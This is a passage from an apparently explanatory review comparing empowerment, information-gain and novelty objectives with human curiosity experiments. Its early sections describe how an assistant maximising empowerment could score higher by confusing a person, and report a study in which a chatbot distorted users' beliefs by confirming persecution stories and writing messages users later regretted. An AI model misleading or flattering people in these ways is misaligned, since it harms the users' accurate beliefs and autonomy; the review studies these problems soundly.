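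These predictions come from simple models and informal arguments. The experiment in the 2025 paper tested a much easier case. A simulated person stood on one side of a locked door, with their goal on the other side, and the AI did not know what the goal was. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. The simulation had only one person, so it could not test whether the AI would deceive them about other people or how it would weigh their power against someone else's.

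### Many options and false beliefs

A person can have every option open and still be badly misled. Imagine a walker who comes to the same fork every day, where one path leads home and the other to the station. The walker always wants to go home but has to rely on a sign, which an AI controls. The three measures give these results:

| Sign | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
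|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Missing | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.58 bits |
| Reversed | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Channel capacity stays the same because both paths remain open, whatever the walker believes. Effective empowerment is zero with a correct sign, because the walker always takes the same path. It rises to 1 bit if the AI removes the sign and the walker has to guess. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment could therefore score higher by confusing the person it was supposed to help. If the walker wanted to go home on half the days and to the station on the others, effective empowerment would be 1 bit in all three cases, even though the reversed sign would always send the walker to the wrong place.

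Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the sensible ranking because it depends on what the walker would achieve. But it covers all the goals a person might have and gives no extra weight to the ones they do have. If the AI talked the walker into wanting to go to the station instead of home, the walker's power would still be 1.58 bits. The figures use $\zeta = 2$, ignore delay, and count three possible goals: getting home, getting to the station, and being at the fork, where the walker already is.

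*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of disempowerment that would count such a change if it went against the person's own values. Under it, someone is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The definition concerns what happens to the person rather than what they are capable of. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to write a public comment about a plan to clear a forest, and send it even though it misrepresents their views. A measure of their options would show no loss, because they could have written a different comment. A prisoner has few options but need not be disempowered in this sense, because they can still understand their situation and act on their own values.

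Sharma and colleagues looked for these problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models rated the conversations, mostly for their potential to disempower users, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does afterwards. About 1 conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. There were signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These last two figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so.

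Claude was not rewarded for empowerment or influence, so the rates don't show how often an agent with that reward would mislead people. But the conversations help show whether influence measured in bits would track the harm. Some users asked for complete messages to send to partners or relatives, apparently sent them word for word, and came back for the next instruction. This is close to the example of the eight commands. Some of these users later regretted what they had sent, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

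The chatbot most commonly distorted beliefs by confirming what users already suspected, including elaborate stories of persecution, and users built on each confirmation. A chatbot that agreed with every such claim would have no effective influence, because its answer would never vary. It could still greatly harm someone who would have given up the belief if the chatbot had disagreed. Measuring influence would also not distinguish harmful deference from ordinary deference, such as following a good doctor's advice, which Sharma and colleagues don't regard as disempowering in itself.

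The study also gives reason to doubt that people would stop listening to a chatbot that misled them, the way Jaques and colleagues expected their agents to ignore an unreliable sender. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Users gave well below average ratings to conversations in which they had acted against their values, often because they already regretted it. People seem to give low ratings to bad influence once they notice it, but someone with a false belief usually doesn't know it is false.

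Developers often use ratings like these to train a preference model, which predicts what replies people will like and helps shape the chatbot's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts meant to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random.

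## What people seek when they are free to look for information

The chatbot users who rated misleading conversations highly got something they wanted, though it may not have helped them. Psychologists who study curiosity face the same difficulty, because people may choose to look at things they would not call useful. Several teams have let people explore freely and compared their choices with the formulas that designers use as intrinsic rewards.

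### Fifty random pictures

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a human version of the noisy-TV problem. Participants moved through a network of 61 pictures by clicking on one of three disks below each picture. Three pictures were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and the experiment ended once a participant had reached a goal five times. Six pictures formed a path to the goals, and two were traps that slowed participants down. The other 50 formed a random region off the path, where one disk under each picture led back to the path and the other two led to another of the 50 at random.

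Everyone reached the same goal picture every time, since the chance of reaching either of the other two was about one in 100 million. The team varied how much that picture was worth. Participants who found 2 francs had good reason to look for a better prize, while those who found 4 francs already had the best one and could not earn more by looking further.

Among the 57 participants in the analysis, those with less valuable goals searched for longer and spent more of their time among the random pictures. The 2-franc group searched for about as long in the fifth round as in the second, whereas an agent rewarded for information gain would gradually have lost interest. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring the random region. They probably weren't lost, because at least three quarters of all participants could draw each link on the path correctly afterwards. The team excluded three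 people from the 4-franc group whose action counts were more than three times the group's average, which it took as a sign of inattention. If those three were exploring, the results understate how long people will keep searching.

The team then fitted four versions of the same learning algorithm to people's choices. One rewarded novelty (how rarely a picture had come up), one rewarded surprise (how unexpected a picture was after the last click), one rewarded information gain about where the disks led, and one had no intrinsic reward. The novelty version fitted most participants best, and the information gain version came second. After 100 jumps among 50 random pictures, a person has seen each picture only about twice, so the pictures are still rare long after it is clear that the jumps are random.

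Novelty in this sense is the reward for rarity that Schmidhuber's later objectives were meant to improve on. The evidence that people seek it is modest. The fitted algorithm predicted just over 40% of people's clicks in the first round, where guessing would predict 33%, and more than 60% in the fifth. It has about 30 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a summary of behaviour that may not match what happens in people's minds.

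### Staying where the learning is

Experiments with learnable material give more support to Schmidhuber's view. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between environments whose events followed noisy but learnable patterns. People were more likely to stay where they were making more learning progress. When they left, their next choice depended on both how much progress they expected and how new the environment looked.

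Young children behave similarly. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), 102 four-year-olds guessed where cartoon characters were hiding and could switch characters at any time. They favoured characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress, and the children who cared more about progress also learned better. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) reports that adults also track their progress when they choose freely among learning activities.

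People don't follow progress alone, though. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search space*, participants who could choose their own games moved gradually from easy to hard ones, but also tended to try the hardest games when these were far beyond their skill. Perhaps people follow progress when they can make some and novelty when they can't. This guess would reconcile these results with those from the random pictures.

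### Playing without a score

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played Crafter, the game from the first OMNI experiment, for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective or visible score. The researchers measured progress mainly by achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and compared it with information gain, empowerment and the entropy of the states a player visited.

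Adults who reached more achievements scored higher on entropy, empowerment and information gain. Among children, achievements were linked to entropy and empowerment but not to information gain. The 2025 preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, had found no link with information gain for adults either, so the adult result has changed since then.

Before calculating anything, the researchers merged game states by hand according to their meaning. They counted two moments as the same if the player was facing the same kind of thing, carried the same items and had just gained the same amount of health, food, water or energy, even if the trees in the background were in different positions. They also left out steps in which the player only moved. The formulas therefore used variables that people had already picked out as important.

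This choice probably explains part of the correlation. Many achievements add an item to the player's inventory, and the inventory is part of the state, so a player who makes more tools almost automatically visits a wider variety of states. Total empowerment is a sum over states, so it also tends to rise with the number of states visited. Successful explorers scored well on these measures, but the results don't show that they were trying to do so.

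"Information gain" also had a narrower meaning here than the divergence between old and new beliefs. A player who had taken an action $N$ times in a given state was credited with $\log(1+N)$ units of information about it, whether or not the action did anything, so pressing a useless button for the first time counted as much as discovering how to make a sword. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children tried many actions that had no effect, which would explain why their information gain was not associated with achievements.

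The AI agents in the study provide better evidence that the choice of states matters. One group earned rewards for entropy calculated from the detailed game display. On the merged states, these agents had less entropy than the other trained agents, probably because the merging removed variety they had collected. Adults got further in about 2,700 actions each than any agent with an intrinsic reward did in a million, though the adults already knew about trees and axes.

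People may also explore by setting themselves goals, which none of the three measures captures. Among ten children who talked to themselves while playing, the share of remarks that stated a goal correlated at 0.80 with their average achievements. The sample is very small, and children who were doing well may have had more goals to talk about.

### Elements that lead to more elements

The best-known evidence that people seek empowerment comes from *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of about 260,000 possible combinations work. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players.

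They defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help create, which is simpler than channel capacity. "Human" leads to 83 elements and "alien" to one. A combination's value is then

$$E(A,B) = P(\text{success}) \sum_i P(i)\,E_i$$

where $P(i)$ is the probability that a successful combination of $A$ and $B$ makes element $i$, and $E_i$ is the number of elements that $i$ leads to. If life and clay had an even chance of combining and could only make a human, the combination would be worth 41.5. Players can't see these probabilities, so the researchers estimated them with neural networks trained on word meanings and on other parts of the game.

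Empowerment predicted players' choices with a regression weight of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for elements they had rarely used. Players were also more likely to continue after making an element with many uses. Recent use of an element had a much larger weight, 1.76, partly because the game leaves elements on the screen after a failed attempt.

A simpler explanation is that players want their next combination to work. An element with many uses is also likely to combine successfully, so the two motives are hard to separate. When Brändle and colleagues compared only combinations with the same actual outcome (success or failure), empowerment still predicted choices, but its weight was only 0.08. In another analysis that controlled for the estimated chance of success, the weight was 0.12. Players therefore seem to care about future options, but much less than the main figure suggests.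 Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, reused the data and also concluded that people combine empowerment with uncertainty. They took their empowerment values from the same neural networks, so this is not an independent check.

In a further experiment, 97 people played the game with ordinary names and pictures, and 98 played it with nonsense names and scrambled pictures. The rules for combining elements were the same. The weight on empowerment was 0.30 in the first version and −0.05 in the second. People may want options just as much in both versions, but while they can guess that "human" will have many uses, they can't guess this about a nonsense name like "vode".

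*What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) tested how much detail people want. Seventy participants changed the temperature, colour or weight of flasks to find out how the flasks affected one another. Before each change, they chose whether to observe the results coarsely, in medium detail or finely. Finer observations distinguished more values but were noisier. Each task ended with a test in which participants had to bring a flask to a target value.

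Participants chose medium detail 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%, and moved towards medium as they gained experience. Information gain predicted these choices less well than a measure of how much changes to a person's own model of the flasks would affect which goals they could reach. Ordinary empowerment was the best predictor of which flask and property they changed. People seem to have wanted only as much detail as the test required, which fits the decision theorists' view. But they knew what kind of test was coming, unlike someone exploring without a task.

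### What people say they want to know

Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, asked people directly. Participants rated how much they wanted to know each of about 40 things, such as how their friends would rate their intelligence, what the unemployment rate is in Europe, or whether they carry a gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. They also rated how useful the answer would be, how they would feel if they knew it or never found out, and how often they thought about the subject. All three predicted the wish to know:

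| Subject | Participants | Usefulness | Feeling | Frequency of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own traits, first study | 80 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Own traits, second study | 176 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Own traits, three weeks later | 124 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Finance | 122 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Finance, three weeks later | 82 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Health | 116 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

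The figures show how much the wish to know, rated from −3 to 3, rises for each extra point on the other ratings. Moving from the lowest usefulness rating to the highest adds about 1.6 points for finance, but only about half a point for people's own traits. Usefulness was the strongest motive for 58% of participants when the subject was health, but for only 20% in the first study of traits.

Adding people's confidence about what they would find out did not improve the predictions, which is a problem for objectives based on uncertainty. However, *People adaptively use information to improve their internal states and external outcomes*, a later study using lotteries, found that people's wish to buy information depended on how good they expected it to make them feel (0.47), how uncertain they were (0.35) and how useful they thought it would be (0.28). These figures come from a replication with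 136 people, which confirmed the original results. Uncertainty may matter more when people are about to learn the outcome of a gamble than when they are wondering what their friends think of them.

### Information sought and information endorsed

All these experiments measure information sought, which is what people choose to look at or say they want. Information endorsed is what people would still think was worth seeking after reflecting on what it did for them. The usefulness ratings are closer to endorsement than clicks are, but people gave them before they learned the information. Mathematicians' judgments about which theorems are main results are closer still, because they already know the theorems and their proofs.

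People sometimes seek information that they would have trouble defending. In *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, accuracy was the strongest motive overall, but many participants also liked sources biased towards good news. Most of these participants were willing to use such a source even when a more accurate one was available and clearly labelled. They were then more confident in the beliefs they formed. Such a person may be glad they got the information because it misled them, so their endorsement is weak evidence that it was useful unless they know how accurate the source was.

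Avoiding information isn't always a mistake. Kelly and Sharot cite a survey in which about half of people wanted to know whether they had a genetic predisposition to cancer and half did not. Someone who declines to learn about a risk they can't reduce might stand by that choice for life. The value people endorse in information can therefore include comfort as well as help with decisions.

The attraction to the random pictures looks more like a failing. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare it to endless scrolling on social media, where each new video is unfamiliar and people keep watching despite having better things to do. A designer who fitted a reward to people's choices in that experiment would get a reward for rarity, and an agent with that reward would keep going back to the random region. If people would regret the time they spent there, the reward would be based on the wrong part of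 human curiosity.

### When chasing novelty pays

The same habit can be very useful elsewhere. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which 12 participants searched for a goal in a network with no random region. A path of seven pictures led to the goal. At each picture, one disk led forward, one did nothing and two led to a trap. Someone clicking at random would get past each picture without being trapped one time in three, so they would complete the path on about one attempt in $3^7$, or 2,187. Reaching the goal this way would take about 10,000 clicks on average, whereas participants needed an average of 118.

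Novelty can explain much of this success. Xu and colleagues defined the novelty of picture $s$ as

$$N(s) = -\log\frac{C_s+1}{t+11}$$

where $C_s$ is the number of times it has come up in $t$ steps, and 11 is the number of pictures. After 100 steps, a trap that has come up 30 times has a novelty of 1.8 bits, while a picture that has not come up at all has 6.8. Because people kept falling into the traps, the rarest pictures were the ones closest to the goal, and looking for something new brought people nearer to it before they knew where it was.

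Whether a search is worthwhile depends on how long someone can use what they find. If it costs $c$ and has a chance $p$ of turning up something better by an amount $d$, which the person can then use $n$ times, it pays when

$$p\,n\,d > c$$

For the 4-franc group, $d$ was zero in money, so searching could not earn them more. Outside a laboratory, though, $n$ can cover the rest of a person's life, and few people can be sure they have already found the best option. A taste for novelty could therefore be a good habit overall, even if it wastes a few minutes in an experiment. Extra clicks also cost participants no money, only time, and some may have enjoyed the pictures.

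*Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes conflicting research on whether curiosity is rational. Dubey and Griffiths argue that it is, because knowledge gained now helps people earn rewards later. However, Gershman and Niv found that people chose a new option in more than 40% of trials, even though their experience suggested that it would give a reward only 20% of the time and a familiar option gave one half the time.

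Open environments don't always reward novelty. Brändle and colleagues had simple programs play *Little Alchemy 2*. One that favoured rarely used elements did only slightly better than one that chose at random, and worse than people. Another that favoured elements with many uses did better than people, but it had access to the game's true rules.

In both picture networks, people could not know in advance whether an unfamiliar picture would lead anywhere, so trying it was reasonable. The clearest reason to call the behaviour a failing is that some participants kept returning to the random region after finding the best prize. An objective could copy people's willingness to try new things but not their reluctance to stop, for example by reducing the reward for novelty once the agent no longer learns from it.
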